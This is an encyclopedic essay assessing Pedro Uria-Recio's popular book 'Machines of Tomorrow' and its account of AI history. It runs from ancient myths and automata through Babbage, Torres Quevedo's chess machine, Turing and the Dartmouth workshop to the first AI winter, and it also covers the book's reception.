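# Pedro Uria-Recio's history of artificial intelligence in "Machines of Tomorrow"

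## The book and the plan of its history

*Machines of Tomorrow: From AI Origins to Superintelligence & Posthumanity* is a popular book about artificial intelligence (AI) by Pedro Uria-Recio, a Spanish business executive who wrote the first edition with an American colleague, Randy McGraw. It was published on 18 February 2024 and has been sold since September 2024 as *How AI Will Shape Our Future*. Much of the book is a history of AI, from Chinese, Greek and Indian stories about artificial people to ChatGPT. Later chapters forecast what AI will do to work, politics and the human body.

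Symbolic AI applies written rules to symbols that stand for things and ideas. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns the strengths of the connections from examples. An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and confidence in it fall sharply, though funding usually does not stop completely, according to a 2024 keynote on the website Dreamsongs.

### The author and the two editions

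Uria-Recio, born in Bilbao in 1980, trained there as a telecommunications engineer and later took an MBA at the University of Chicago. The biography on the Goodreads page for the Spanish edition, *Cómo la IA transformará nuestro futuro* (2024), describes his career after that. He advised telecoms and financial companies at the consultancy McKinsey, then became vice president of analytics at Axiata, a telecoms group active in six Asian markets. He was also chief analytics and AI officer at True Corporation, a Thai telecoms company, where his unit turned telecoms data into products for advertising, credit scoring and consumer research. By April 2026 he was chief data and AI officer at CIMB, a large Southeast Asian bank, according to Money20/20's conference biography, *Pedro Uria-Recio*.

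Uria-Recio writes as someone who applies AI in companies and has no training as a historian. In *Author Interview*, published by the machine learning newsletter TheAIML, he said his interest in AI began with master's courses in data-driven marketing and advanced statistics. He also said that much of what people call AI today consists of linear and logistic regression, which are standard statistical methods for predicting a quantity or a probability from data. That accurately describes corporate analytics but not the research that produced ChatGPT. Uria-Recio runs a podcast to promote the book, *How AI Will Shape Our Future*, and its episode on the book's references lists historical books, news, academic papers and statements by the World Economic Forum. This list suggests that the history draws mainly on published accounts.

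McGraw's background is also in business. He held strategy and digital posts at DIRECTV, Singtel and Amazon Japan, and at the time of the interview he was investing, consulting and preparing for a doctorate in ministry. Kev Chilton, reviewing *Machines of Tomorrow* on Goodreads in June 2024, named both men as authors, but the publicity for the retitled edition credits only Uria-Recio.

The argument seems to have changed less between the two editions than the credits. Both blurbs include almost the same questions, about jobs, China, synthetic biology and what to demand of political leaders, and present the history as preparation for them. The newer edition's cover is modelled on the 1927 poster for the film *Metropolis*, with its metal robot.

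### Two histories that meet

The podcast is the best guide to the order of the chapters because its episodes kept the chapter numbers. The episodes were released out of sequence, with chapter 24 in October 2024 and chapter 1 at the end of January 2025. The titles in the table come from the episode lists headed by Uria-Recio's *Chapter 1* (2025) and *Chapter 20* (2024), and from the separate pages for *Chapter 6* and *Chapter 11*.

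| Chapter | Title |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ancient Myths About Artificially Created Beings |
| 2 | Science Fiction from Frankenstein to the Space Race |
| 3 | Philosophers, Mathematicians, and the First Computer |
| 6 | Expert Systems and the Second AI Winter |
| 9 | Prelude to Artificial General Intelligence |
| 11 | The Great Debate: Symbolic or Analog Logic |
| 12 | The Muscular Strength of the Robotic Arm |
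| 17 | The Japanese Dilemma: Immigration or Humanoids |
| 20 | Robotics Expands into Cyborgs |
| 21 | AI Supercharges Synthetic Biology |
| 22 | AI Utopia: Redistribution, Sustainability, Equity |
| 24 | China and the Cold War of Artificial Intelligence |
| Epilogue | Staying Ahead |

The book reaches the Dartmouth workshop, the 1956 summer meeting that launched AI as a field of research, between chapters 3 and 6. Chapter 6 then covers expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that applied rules collected from human specialists. The book goes on to machine learning, in which programs improve by finding patterns in data, and generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. Chapter 9 is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. The book then goes back several centuries to automata, machines built to move by themselves, and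 follows their development through industrial arms to humanoid robots.

The book starts its history twice because of its thesis, which Uria-Recio sums up as "AI is our new mind. Robotics, our new body." The first history, of the mind, runs from Aristotle's logic through the computer to programs that learn and write. The second, of the body, runs "from Leonardo to Boston Dynamics" in the words of the publicity (Boston Dynamics is an American maker of walking robots). The two join in chapters 20 and 21, where machine parts enter the human body and AI helps to redesign living tissue. The myths and the science fiction come before the split because the artificial people in those stories have both minds and bodies.

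Uria-Recio calls the meeting point "interlace", the gradual merging of humans with AI. He described three routes to it in the interview with TheAIML. Cyborg technology replaces or extends parts of the body with machines. Brain-computer interfaces pass signals between a brain and a computer. Synthetic biology, with AI's help, would let people rewrite DNA, for example to lower the risk of cancer or to see in the dark. He argued that over centuries these changes will turn humanity into one or more new species. Shortform's *1-Page Book Summary of How AI Will Shape Our Future*, a commercial digest, notes that he sees this as a departure from evolution by genetic inheritance and calls the resulting age "Posthumanity".

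He told the interviewer that he avoids judging whether interlace is good or bad, but his forecast is hardly neutral. He expects the first enhancements to be expensive, so the rich will get them first and people will divide into castes according to how far they have merged with machines.

The history thus leads towards a merger of humans and AI. When the interviewer asked how AI would describe its own rise, Uria-Recio replied that people in ancient China, Greece and India dreamed of artificial beings, that the obsession lasted for centuries until they succeeded, and that they then saw merging with what they had made as the way forward. This is an admirably clear summary of a 470-page book. In such a story, however, early episodes matter for what they lead to. Tellers of myths in ancient China had no plan to develop AI, and a historian whose story ends in a merger will tend to find wishes for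 one at the beginning.

Separating the history of the mind from that of the body also has drawbacks. The book covers some decades twice. The 1980s appear in chapter 6 with expert systems and again in chapter 11 with "Nouvelle AI", a movement that built simple robots to react directly to their surroundings. Shakey, a wheeled robot that researchers in California began building in the 1960s, appears in the robot history although it was also a landmark of symbolic AI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, the leading figure of Nouvelle AI, argued that intelligence grows out of a body's interactions with the world. On that view, a history of the mind is incomplete without the body.

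The wording of these sources may not be Uria-Recio's own. The podcast's chapter descriptions refer to him in the third person, and those for chapters 6, 11 and 12 mention "the excerpt", as if a person or program had summarised a piece of text. The description of chapter 17 repeats a summary of the whole book and does not mention Japan, immigration or humanoids. Shortform's digest is also a paraphrase. Even the interview was put into print by others, and in it Uria-Recio says that everyone who has tried to predict the arrival of AGI "must be corrected", where he plainly meant that they had all been wrong. The sources are good evidence of which subjects the book covers and in what order, but a wrong date or name that appears only in a description may be the describer's mistake.

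### Other histories of AI

Uria-Recio was far from the first to start with myths. Pamela McCorduck, an American writer, did so in *Machines Who Think* (1979), the first well-known history of the field. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Pamela McCorduck*, the host recalled the book's most famous idea, that AI began with an "ancient wish to forge the gods". Uria-Recio's first chapter takes much the same view, 45 years later. But McCorduck knew the founders of the field and spent a lot of time with them, an advantage no later author can have.

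Nils Nilsson's *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010) also opens with dreams of artificial beings in legend and fiction. It then presents clues from philosophy, biology and engineering before the 1950s, and describes the research itself in technical detail. Nilsson, who had worked on the robot Shakey, covers robots and programs together in a single chronology.

Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, gives antiquity little space in *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He starts with Alan Turing, the British mathematician who described a universal computing machine in 1936, then covers symbolic AI, expert systems, the robots of the 1980s and neural networks. Like Uria-Recio, Wooldridge ends by looking ahead, and he considers what might go wrong with AI and whether a machine could be conscious, but he is far more sceptical.

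Up to chapter 9, Uria-Recio's plan is close to the standard one for histories of AI, which runs from symbolic AI through disappointment to neural networks. Aalto University's course page *Milestones and AI Cycles* follows this sequence from 1956 onwards. A popular guide from SAP Press follows it too, opening with a famous hoax and then covering Turing, expert systems, "Winter and Spring" and neural networks.

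His contribution is mostly in how he arranges the material and how much space he gives each topic. He gives robots their own history and science fiction its own chapter near the front, treating science fiction as a source of ideas about the future. The forecast takes up a large share of the book, with chapters on geopolitics and redistribution that a historian of AI would probably leave to someone else. He also relates AI's history to the economy. One Goodreads reviewer praised him for connecting the development of AI with the dot-com boom and the 2008 financial crisis, and in the interview he tied the first AI winter to the 1973 oil crisis. An executive may well notice such links sooner than a computer scientist would, whether or not they all hold up.

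### Reception

By May 2026 the book had an average rating of about 4.3 out of five on Goodreads. It had 72 ratings across all editions: 35 of five stars, 26 of four, nine of three, two of two and none of one. In March 2026 the total shown on the page for the Spanish paperback, *Cómo la IA Transformará Nuestro Futuro* (2024), was 68.

The written reviews need more care, because twelve of the 21 come from accounts that have posted only one review. Five date from 24 to 27 February 2024, within ten days of first publication, and the other seven from 26 September to 6 October 2024, around the reissue. Nobody with a longer record of reviewing posted in either period. The twelve reviews are nearly all glowing, but this pattern makes them weak evidence of what an ordinary buyer thought. It does not prove bad faith, since friends, colleagues and readers recruited for a launch could all produce it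 with sincere reviews. On the Audible page for the audiobook, *How AI Will Shape Our Future*, some of the positive reviews are labelled as coming from listeners who received the title free.

The other nine reviews are more useful, and most of them are favourable too. They praise the book mainly for its breadth. Brent Felipe was impressed by the research and the long list of references, and a Spanish reader, Raúl, preferred it to books by better-known authors on AI. Chilton recommended it but warned that some readers would find it too optimistic about AI's potential.

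Readers have complained about repetition and constant cross-references between chapters. Pavel Antoci, who listened to the audiobook over a couple of months, thought the cross-references looked like padding. Pablo, writing in Spanish in June 2025, said the repetitive tone of some parts reminded him of AI-generated text, though he allowed that it might just be the author's style. The plan of the book probably contributes to the repetition. Uria-Recio tells the story of the same decades twice and wants both versions to support one thesis, so he has to keep reminding readers of what they read earlier.

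In December 2024, one reviewer called the book's survey of AI thorough but doubted its thesis that human and artificial intelligence would ever join. The reviewer also faulted Uria-Recio for passing over neuromorphic computing, the design of chips that imitate nerve cells. Someone who rejects interlace can still use most of the history, including the chapters on expert systems and robot arms, and loses only the reason for telling the two stories side by side.

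The book's publicity quotes no professional critics, and as late as June 2025 it cited no newspaper, trade magazine or scholarly journal. It quotes Pascal Bornet, a speaker and social media influencer, and Paul J. Morrissey, a professor at Liverpool John Moores University whose praise is dated three days before publication. The other quotations come from readers. A publisher would normally print a favourable review from any of these publications, so one is unlikely to have appeared by then, but a critical or little-noticed review may exist.

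## From myths and automata to the first computers

Uria-Recio begins with old stories in which somebody makes an artificial person. In *Ancient Myths About Artificially Created Beings* (2025), the podcast's description of chapter 1, he argues that these stories reveal a deep human longing to create and understand ourselves, and that they warn against hubris and creations that outdo their makers.

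### Stories of made beings

Shortform lists Uria-Recio's examples of artificial beings in myth and legend. In the *Liezi*, a Taoist book traditionally credited to the philosopher Lie Yukou, a craftsman presents a king of the Zhou dynasty with a figure that moves, sings and strikes graceful poses. The Greek stories include the sculptor Pygmalion, whose statue of a woman came to life, and the smith god Hephaestus, who made moving servants of gold and fire-breathing bulls. In the Indian story, from the Buddhist text *Lokapannatti*, the emperor Ashoka has an army of mechanical soldiers. In a medieval European legend, the German scholar Albertus Magnus built a metal head that could answer questions.

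Some of these stories are more recent than the digest suggests. It traces the idea to the Zhou dynasty (11th century to 256 BC), when the *Liezi* tale is set, but most scholars think the surviving text took shape around AD 300 or later, partly from older material. The *Lokapannatti* dates from the 11th or 12th century AD, more than a thousand years after Ashoka. The three civilisations also had some contact with each other. In the Indian legend, the secret of the mechanical soldiers comes from "Rome", meaning the Greek and Roman West, so the stories are weak evidence that separate peoples all had the same wish.

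Adrienne Mayor, a historian of science at Stanford, had made much the same case in far more detail five years earlier in *Gods and Robots* (2018). The book covers Greek, Roman, Indian and Chinese myths, starting with Talos, a bronze giant whom Hephaestus built to guard Crete. Science News' *Our fascination with robots goes all the way back to antiquity* retells how Talos hurls rocks at Jason's crew until the sorceress Medea unsettles him with her gaze. He stumbles, cuts his ankle and loses the ichor, the fluid of the immortal gods, that runs through his single vein. Mayor points out that ancient medical texts recommended a thick vein at the ankle for bloodletting. She takes this as a sign that the Greeks used what they knew of living bodies to imagine how a manufactured one would work. Talos supports her argument better than Pygmalion's statue, which a goddess brings to life without any mechanism.

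Uria-Recio's warning about machines that surpass people fits only some of his examples. Mayor also finds a warning in the myths, and told Stanford News (2019) that none of them "has a good ending once the artificial beings are sent to Earth". That is true of Talos, and of Pandora, the artificial woman who released a jar of miseries among humans. But in the Roman poet Ovid's version, Pygmalion marries his statue and they have a child. In the *Liezi*, the figure winks at the king's concubines, and the craftsman saves his own life by taking it apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and lacquer. The king then marvels that human skill can rival the creator's. If the tale has a warning, it is for other craftsmen, since two famous inventors stop boasting about their work when they hear of the figure.

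The wish is harder to test, because gods do most of the making in the Greek stories, and anyone who searches the myths of three civilisations for artificial people will find a few. When an ancient writer gives a reason for wanting such things, it is practical. Aristotle, who appears in Uria-Recio's book as a logician, remarked in the *Politics* that if shuttles could weave by themselves, like the self-moving tripods of Hephaestus, masters would not need slaves. Hephaestus's golden women are servants and Talos is a guard, so the stories show a wish for labour and protection at least as clearly as a longing to understand ourselves.

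Some classicists dislike the comparison. In *Gods and Robots*, a review of Mayor's book, Emma Gee (2019) called the book a mishmash whose parallels depend largely on Mayor's choice of words. Mayor describes Pandora as an "evil fembot" and Talos as a kind of cyborg. She also notes that Talos conforms to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, but Gee does not think this makes him a robot. Gee wanted more on how the Greeks themselves compared living things with devices. The philosopher Empedocles explained breathing by analogy with a water clock, and Plato's *Timaeus* presents the universe as the work of a craftsman. Other scholars accept the modern vocabulary more readily. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Narratives*, an academic collection, opens with a chapter by Genevieve Liveley and Sam Thomas on Homer's machines, subtitled "AI in Antiquity".

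Gee's objection counts for more against Uria-Recio than against Mayor, because his account depends on the myths being the start of a line that ends in interlace. He anticipates the objection. According to Shortform, he concedes that it may be too early to speak of robots or AI two thousand years before either existed, and claims that the stories express an aspiration. That modest claim is reasonable, but Shortform also credits him with a bolder one, that the ancient narratives laid the groundwork for AI and robotics. To support it, he would need evidence that engineers took ideas from them. Mayor treats even the ancient case as an open question. In Rorotoko's *Gods and Robots* (2019), she asks whether myths inspired the craftsmen who built real moving figures, and observes that many of their machines alluded to mythological characters. These allusions show that the craftsmen took subjects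 from myth, but they are little evidence of where the methods came from.

The myths may have had more effect on the public than on engineers. The University of Melbourne's *'Artificial intelligence' myths have existed for centuries* suggests that investors believe in AI partly because it reminds them of Prometheus, who gave humans fire in Greek myth. This reverses Uria-Recio's argument by using the old stories to explain why people now expect so much of AI rather than why anyone invented it.

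Uria-Recio adds very little to Mayor's account of the myths themselves. He includes the legend of Albertus Magnus, which falls outside her period, and continues the story to the present, but his other examples come from traditions she had already covered. They were also familiar in writing about AI by 2024. Jennifer Bourne, in *The Ancient Imagination Behind China's AI Ambition*, had discussed the *Liezi* tale alongside Mayor's Greek examples, and two authors interviewed in TechRadar's *If we don't like it, we'll kill it* also began their book on AI with Greek myths.

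### Science fiction

The second chapter covers Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) and the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Čapek's play introduced the word "robot", which his brother Josef suggested, from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. The play's robots are factory-made workers of artificial flesh, closer to Frankenstein's creature than to a metal machine. They fulfil Aristotle's wish for tools that replace slaves, but they have become slaves themselves, and they rise up and kill almost everybody.

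In *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), Jonathan Swift describes an engine meant to produce knowledge by shuffling words at random. An author interviewed by TechRadar called it a satirical ancestor of generative AI. A history that starts with *Frankenstein* misses this story, which is closer to today's AI than *Frankenstein* is.

Uria-Recio told TheAIML that science fiction influences reality, and he talked most about HAL, the computer in *2001* that turns on its crew. AI research also influenced the film. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky advised its director, Stanley Kubrick, and HAL's abilities reflected what specialists in the 1960s expected by the end of the century. Uria-Recio also uses the film as a record of their overconfidence.

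The podcast wrongly calls the robot in Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927), the model for the second edition's cover, the first robot in cinema. It is the first that most people remember, but Georges Méliès had filmed a clown with an automaton as early as 1897. *The Master Mystery*, a serial starring Harry Houdini, had shown a metal automaton by 1919, and the Italian film *The Mechanical Man* (1921) featured a giant remote-controlled one.

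### Automata

Uria-Recio follows real automata from ancient Greece through the medieval Islamic world to Europe. In the fourth century BC, according to Rorotoko's page, Plato's friend Archytas made the first model of a bird that could fly. Ctesibius, Philo and Heron, engineers associated with Alexandria, designed singing birds, moving serpents and servants that poured wine. Heron, whom Prospect dates to the first century AD, also wrote about how to build such devices. One of his was a small theatre that rolled on stage by itself. A falling weight pulled a cord wound round the axle, and pegs on the axle reversed the winding at chosen points, so the cart went forward, stopped and came back. The operator could change the route by rewinding the cord differently.

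Arabic translations preserved several Greek works on mechanics, including Philo's work on devices driven by air and water. In ninth-century Baghdad, the three Banu Musa brothers described about a hundred devices, among them a self-playing flute. In 1206 the engineer al-Jazari published designs and building instructions for mechanical musicians and servants. Uria-Recio correctly places these men between the Greeks and the Europeans, though popular histories of AI often leave them out.

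He also draws a comparison with the Industrial Revolution. The best historical link between the two is the loom. Jacques de Vaucanson, who amazed Paris in the 1730s with a mechanical flute player and a duck that seemed to digest its food, later inspected the French silk industry and built an automatic loom in 1745. Joseph-Marie Jacquard drew on it for his loom of 1804, which wove patterns from punched cards. The English mathematician Charles Babbage then adopted punched cards for the Analytical Engine, his design for a calculating machine. Automata thus led to computers as well as robots, a connection that is hard to show in a book that puts automata in the history of the body and Babbage in the history of the mind.

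### Logic, probability and conditioned dogs

The third chapter covers the people whose ideas went into the computer. It begins with Aristotle and the syllogism. From "all humans are mortal" and "Socrates is human" it follows that Socrates is mortal, and the same form of argument works with other terms. According to Shortform, Uria-Recio notes that syllogisms look simple today but were the first systematic way of deriving conclusions, which is fundamental to how computers operate. Logic reached computers through George Boole, who turned it into a kind of algebra in 1847, and Claude Shannon, who showed in 1937 that electrical switches could carry out that algebra. The podcast's short description of the chapter names neither man.

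It does name Al-Khwarizmi, the ninth-century Baghdad mathematician who set out step-by-step methods for solving equations, and whose name in its Latin form became the word "algorithm". It credits Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman, with a contribution to algorithms too, but his subject was probability. His theorem, published in 1763 after his death, is a rule for revising a belief when new evidence arrives:

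P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis, E is the evidence, and P(H | E) is the probability of H once E is known. Suppose that 1% of emails are fraudulent, and that the word "urgent" appears in 50% of those and 2% of the others. The word then appears in about 2.5% of all emails, and the probability that an email containing it is fraudulent is 0.5 × 0.01 / 0.0248, or about 20%. Spam filters used this method for years.

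Gottfried Leibniz clearly belongs in the list. He built a calculating machine, described binary arithmetic and hoped for a symbolic language in which people could settle disputes by calculation. René Descartes is an odder choice. He thought that animals were machines, but in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) he argued that no machine could arrange words to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. He proposed conversation as the way to tell a person from a machine three centuries before Turing.

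Uria-Recio's broad history includes Ivan Pavlov and Clark Hull, a surprising and useful addition because most short histories of AI leave out psychology before the 1940s. Pavlov showed that dogs learn to salivate at a signal that regularly comes before food. Hull, an American psychologist, wanted to explain such learning without appealing to a mind, and in 1929 he and a colleague published a mechanical device that imitated the conditioned reflex. The chapter description calls the role of psychologists like these crucial. That overstates Hull's role, since his machines had little influence on later AI. The description fits Pavlov better, because researchers in the 1980s drew on models of his kind of conditioning when they developed reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

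### The Analytical Engine and El Ajedrecista

The chapter description's "first computers" include Babbage's Analytical Engine and El Ajedrecista ("the chess player"), a machine by the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo, although neither was quite a computer.

In the 1830s, Babbage designed the first general-purpose computer, the Analytical Engine. The design had a "mill" for arithmetic, a "store" for numbers, and punched cards to control it. The machine could have repeated steps and chosen between them according to earlier results. His collaborator Ada Lovelace saw that it need not be limited to numbers and might even compose music, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*. Babbage had a large model under construction when he died in 1871, but nobody built the full machine.

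Torres finished his chess machine in 1912. According to González Redondo, a historian at the Complutense University of Madrid, he presented it at a Spanish scientific congress on 16 June 1913, a year before the Paris showing that other accounts treat as its debut. It played only one endgame, a white king and rook against a black king. The white king began on a8 and the rook on b7, and the opponent could put the black king anywhere on the six rows below, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *El Ajedrecista*. Electrical contacts registered the opponent's move, and mechanical arms made the reply. The machine also detected illegal moves, according to Lynette Webb's *Celebrating Leonardo Torres-Quevedo, Spanish inventor of the world's first computer game* (2012).

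Luke McShane (2022), in *El Ajedrecista*, a chess column in the *Spectator*, reconstructed how it seems to have chosen a move. It worked through these rules in order and acted on the first that applied:

1. The three columns at each edge of the board form a zone. If the black king is in the same zone as the rook, move the rook to the opposite side.
2. If the rook is more than one row from the black king, move it one row closer.
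3. If the kings are more than two rows apart, move the white king one row closer.
4. If the kings are exactly two rows apart, count how many columns apart they are. If the number is odd, make a waiting move with the rook, one column sideways. If it is even but not zero, move the white king one column towards the black king. If it is zero, move the rook forward one row and give check.

The black king cannot cross the row that the rook controls. When the two kings face each other, the white king guards the squares in front of the black king, so a check from the rook forces the black king back a row. The machine repeats this until the black king reaches the edge of the board and has nowhere to go.

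The method is slow. In McShane's sample game it needs 20 moves from a position where a modern program mates in 11, though McShane seems to break his own rules at move 16 by moving the king instead of the rook when the kings are three columns apart. The Torres Quevedo Museum, in Google Arts & Culture's *The Chess Player*, gives a maximum of 63 moves for the second version, which Torres's son Gonzalo built under his direction. The Chess Programming Wiki puts the limit for the first version at under 50 and reports that the second used the same method, so the two figures conflict unless they assume different starting positions. The difference matters because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

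El Ajedrecista was new because it responded to its opponent. *Essays on Automatics* (Torres y Quevedo, 1982), the English version of a paper first published in 1913–14, describes the usual automaton as a mechanism with its own power source, such as a spring, that performs the same acts every time regardless of outside influences. Vaucanson's flute player was an automaton of this type. The 18th-century chess-playing "Mechanical Turk" responded to its opponents only because it had a man inside.

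Torres finished his machine, but it was not a general computer, as Babbage's unfinished machine would have been. Torres built the rules into the circuits, so nobody could have made it play a different endgame or do a sum without rebuilding it. It also did not look ahead or learn. His paper contains a complete design for an automatic calculator as well, which the IEEE Computer Society's *Leonardo Torres y Quevedo* describes, but that machine was also designed for a single job, calculating the formula *ax*(*y* − *z*)² for successive sets of values.

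Popular histories written in English rarely include Torres. According to Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main American computing society, he was famous in Spain and France but has been largely forgotten in English- and German-speaking countries. Uria-Recio had good reason to remember Torres, a fellow Spanish engineer who spent much of his youth in Bilbao. Torres also belongs in the book because El Ajedrecista shows more clearly than almost any other early machine how a few written rules can produce behaviour that looks intelligent.

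However, the digest goes too far in calling the computer the result of a "collaborative endeavor" over several centuries. Brian Randell (1982), in *From Analytical Engine to Electronic Digital Computer*, studied Torres alongside the Irish accountant Percy Ludgate and the American engineer Vannevar Bush. All three knew of Babbage's engine and took it further, but they apparently did not know of one another. Inventors in this period often started again from Babbage for this reason.

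### Von Neumann and Turing

Shortform dates the "initial computer" to 1945. That date fits ENIAC, an electronic machine that John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert built at the University of Pennsylvania, which ran its first calculations at the end of that year. But Konrad Zuse had a programmable machine working in Berlin in 1941, and British codebreakers were using Colossus by early 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Bletchley Park, where Colossus ran, the birthplace of the electronic digital computer.

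The chapter ends with a computer design that also dates from 1945. Operators of ENIAC had to set switches and plug in cables by hand for every new task. In June 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann described a successor, EDVAC, that would keep its instructions in the same memory as its numbers. A control unit fetches an instruction from memory, carries it out and goes on to the next, so changing the task only requires loading different instructions. Most computers still use this design, known as the "von Neumann architecture".

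Eckert and Mauchly disputed the credit for the rest of their lives. They had discussed storing instructions in memory before von Neumann joined the project in 1944, and they thought he had written up the whole group's ideas. His colleague Herman Goldstine circulated the report with only von Neumann's name on it, and its publication later damaged Eckert and Mauchly's patent claims. Von Neumann supplied the clear logical description that other builders copied, so he deserves credit too. But the chapter description names only him, and an account of the computer's origins should also credit Eckert and Mauchly.

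Five years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?", which he found too vague, with a test based on a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

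Later writers often simplify Turing's test into a definition. Cordero, for example, says the idea is that a machine is intelligent if it can convince an outside observer. Turing was more careful. He allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still be so unlike a person that it would lose the game, so failing the test does not prove that a machine cannot think. The podcast's description of chapter 3 fairly credits the test with an impact on "our understanding of intelligence", but it does not explain the rules or mention the last part of Turing's paper, where he suggested building a machine with a mind like a child's and teaching it.

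## The Dartmouth workshop, symbolic AI and the AI winters

Six years after Turing's paper, a small group of American researchers named the attempt to make machines think "artificial intelligence" and met for a summer to discuss it. Summaries of Uria-Recio's book describe this 1956 Dartmouth workshop as the birth of AI and count John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky among the field's pioneers. The story then moves from early optimism to a first winter, the boom and collapse of expert systems, and a second winter. The recovery starts with backpropagation, which trains a neural network by passing its error backwards to adjust each connection.

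### A summer at Dartmouth

McCarthy was a new assistant professor at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire when he, Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM wrote the proposal for the workshop. The proposal, dated 31 August 1955, was apparently the first document to use the phrase "artificial intelligence", according to the Computer History Museum's *The 1956 Dartmouth Workshop and its Immediate Consequences*. The four men asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 so that ten people could work together for two months. They started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. This is only a working assumption in the proposal, although the museum writes that they hoped to prove it. They expected one summer's work to produce "a significant advance" on at least one hard problem, such as language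 or the forming of concepts.

The foundation paid $7,500. Participants came and went, and they never agreed on a common approach. Pamela McCorduck told the Lex Fridman Podcast that only Allen Newell and Herbert Simon arrived with a working program, while everybody else had ideas for how to write one. Newell claimed at the meeting to have solved many of the problems that the others were still considering. That was an exaggeration, but he and Simon had the most to show, and an account of Dartmouth built around McCarthy and Minsky overlooks them.

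Uria-Recio calls Dartmouth a birth, and *Appendix I*, a short history by Stanford's AI100 project, also says the field was "officially born and christened" there. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, is more sceptical. In *Conjoined Twins* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), he describes AI as a brand that researchers at a few elite institutions used to win support for their work. Much of that work was already under way. Shannon and McCarthy were editing a book on automata theory that covered similar ground, and neural networks belonged to cybernetics, the study of how animals and machines steer themselves towards goals. At a series of conferences from 1946 to 1953, cyberneticists had debated how alike brains and computers were. Edmund Berkeley, who wrote the first popular book on computers in 1949, thought that every computer was a thinking machine because it handled information as a brain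 does. McCarthy's group more cautiously reserved the word "thinking" for tasks that were hard to program.

McCarthy later wrote that he chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid association with cybernetics and its founder, Norbert Wiener. "Neuron nets" were one of the seven topics in the Dartmouth proposal, but by the 1970s the field's leaders had narrowed AI to symbolic methods. Dartmouth deserves much less credit for the field's ideas than for its name and for bringing together McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon, who founded the three leading American laboratories and had all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, by 1975. A history that ends with the triumph of neural networks would do better to start with cybernetics, where the early research on them took place.

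### Early programs and early promises

Newell and Simon's program, the Logic Theorist, proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. It worked backward from each theorem, looking for statements that would imply it, then for statements that would imply those, until it reached one already known to be true. The possibilities formed a branching tree, and the program used rules of thumb called heuristics to choose which branches to abandon. It eventually proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. Newell and Simon tried to extend the approach to all kinds of problems with the General Problem Solver, but the results were disappointing.

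The difficulty came partly from the number of possibilities a program had to check. Suppose a program can choose among ten actions at each step of a plan and can check a thousand plans a second. It can check every six-step plan in about 17 minutes, but checking every twelve-step plan would take about 32 years. Heuristics reduce the number of plans to check, but a heuristic that works for logic may be useless for planning a journey. In the 1970s, computer scientists found that many of the central problems in AI belonged to a class for which nobody knew an efficient general method.

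Minsky's students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) avoided the problem by limiting their programs to very small worlds. In 1971 Terry Winograd finished SHRDLU, which answered typed English questions and obeyed commands about a simulated table of coloured blocks. The program could work out what "it" referred to and explain its earlier actions. Winograd wrote a separate routine for each verb, which was possible only because there was so little to talk about. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts that Winograd later said he had carefully scripted the famous demonstration dialogue and that the program was never reliable, even within its tiny world.

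Arthur Samuel, who attended the workshop, wrote a draughts program at IBM that improved by playing against itself. The program was one of the first working examples of machine learning.

Uria-Recio told TheAIML that researchers in the 1960s expected artificial general intelligence within a few decades, and he blamed their failure on over-optimism and some arrogance. He is, if anything, lenient, since Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years. Simon thought more people would then work as elephant drivers and wheelbarrow pushers, and fewer as scientists and executives.

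### The 1970s

When the interviewer asked for the most embarrassing event of AI's teenage years, Uria-Recio chose the first winter. He said that after the oil crisis of 1973 and the withdrawal of US government money, "everything stopped until the 1980s". Government money did become harder to get, but the oil crisis is unlikely to have been the main cause, because the embargo began in October 1973, after both events that historians usually discuss.

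In Britain, the Science Research Council commissioned the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI and published his report in 1973. Lighthill supported practical automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but he opposed funding work meant to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence, including building robots. Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, then the country's most important centre for AI. He doubts that a report on one controversial laboratory caused an international collapse.

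The other was American and came out of the Vietnam War. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford and without competitive review. Members of Congress worried about military influence over universities, and in 1969 they passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted defence money to research with a direct military purpose. In 1973 they applied the rule explicitly to ARPA, by then renamed DARPA. George Heilmeier, the agency's director from 1975, demanded clearer applications. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, credits him with mediating between the generals and the researchers, and calls the decade "an immensely fruitful time period" for AI despite the doubts about it.

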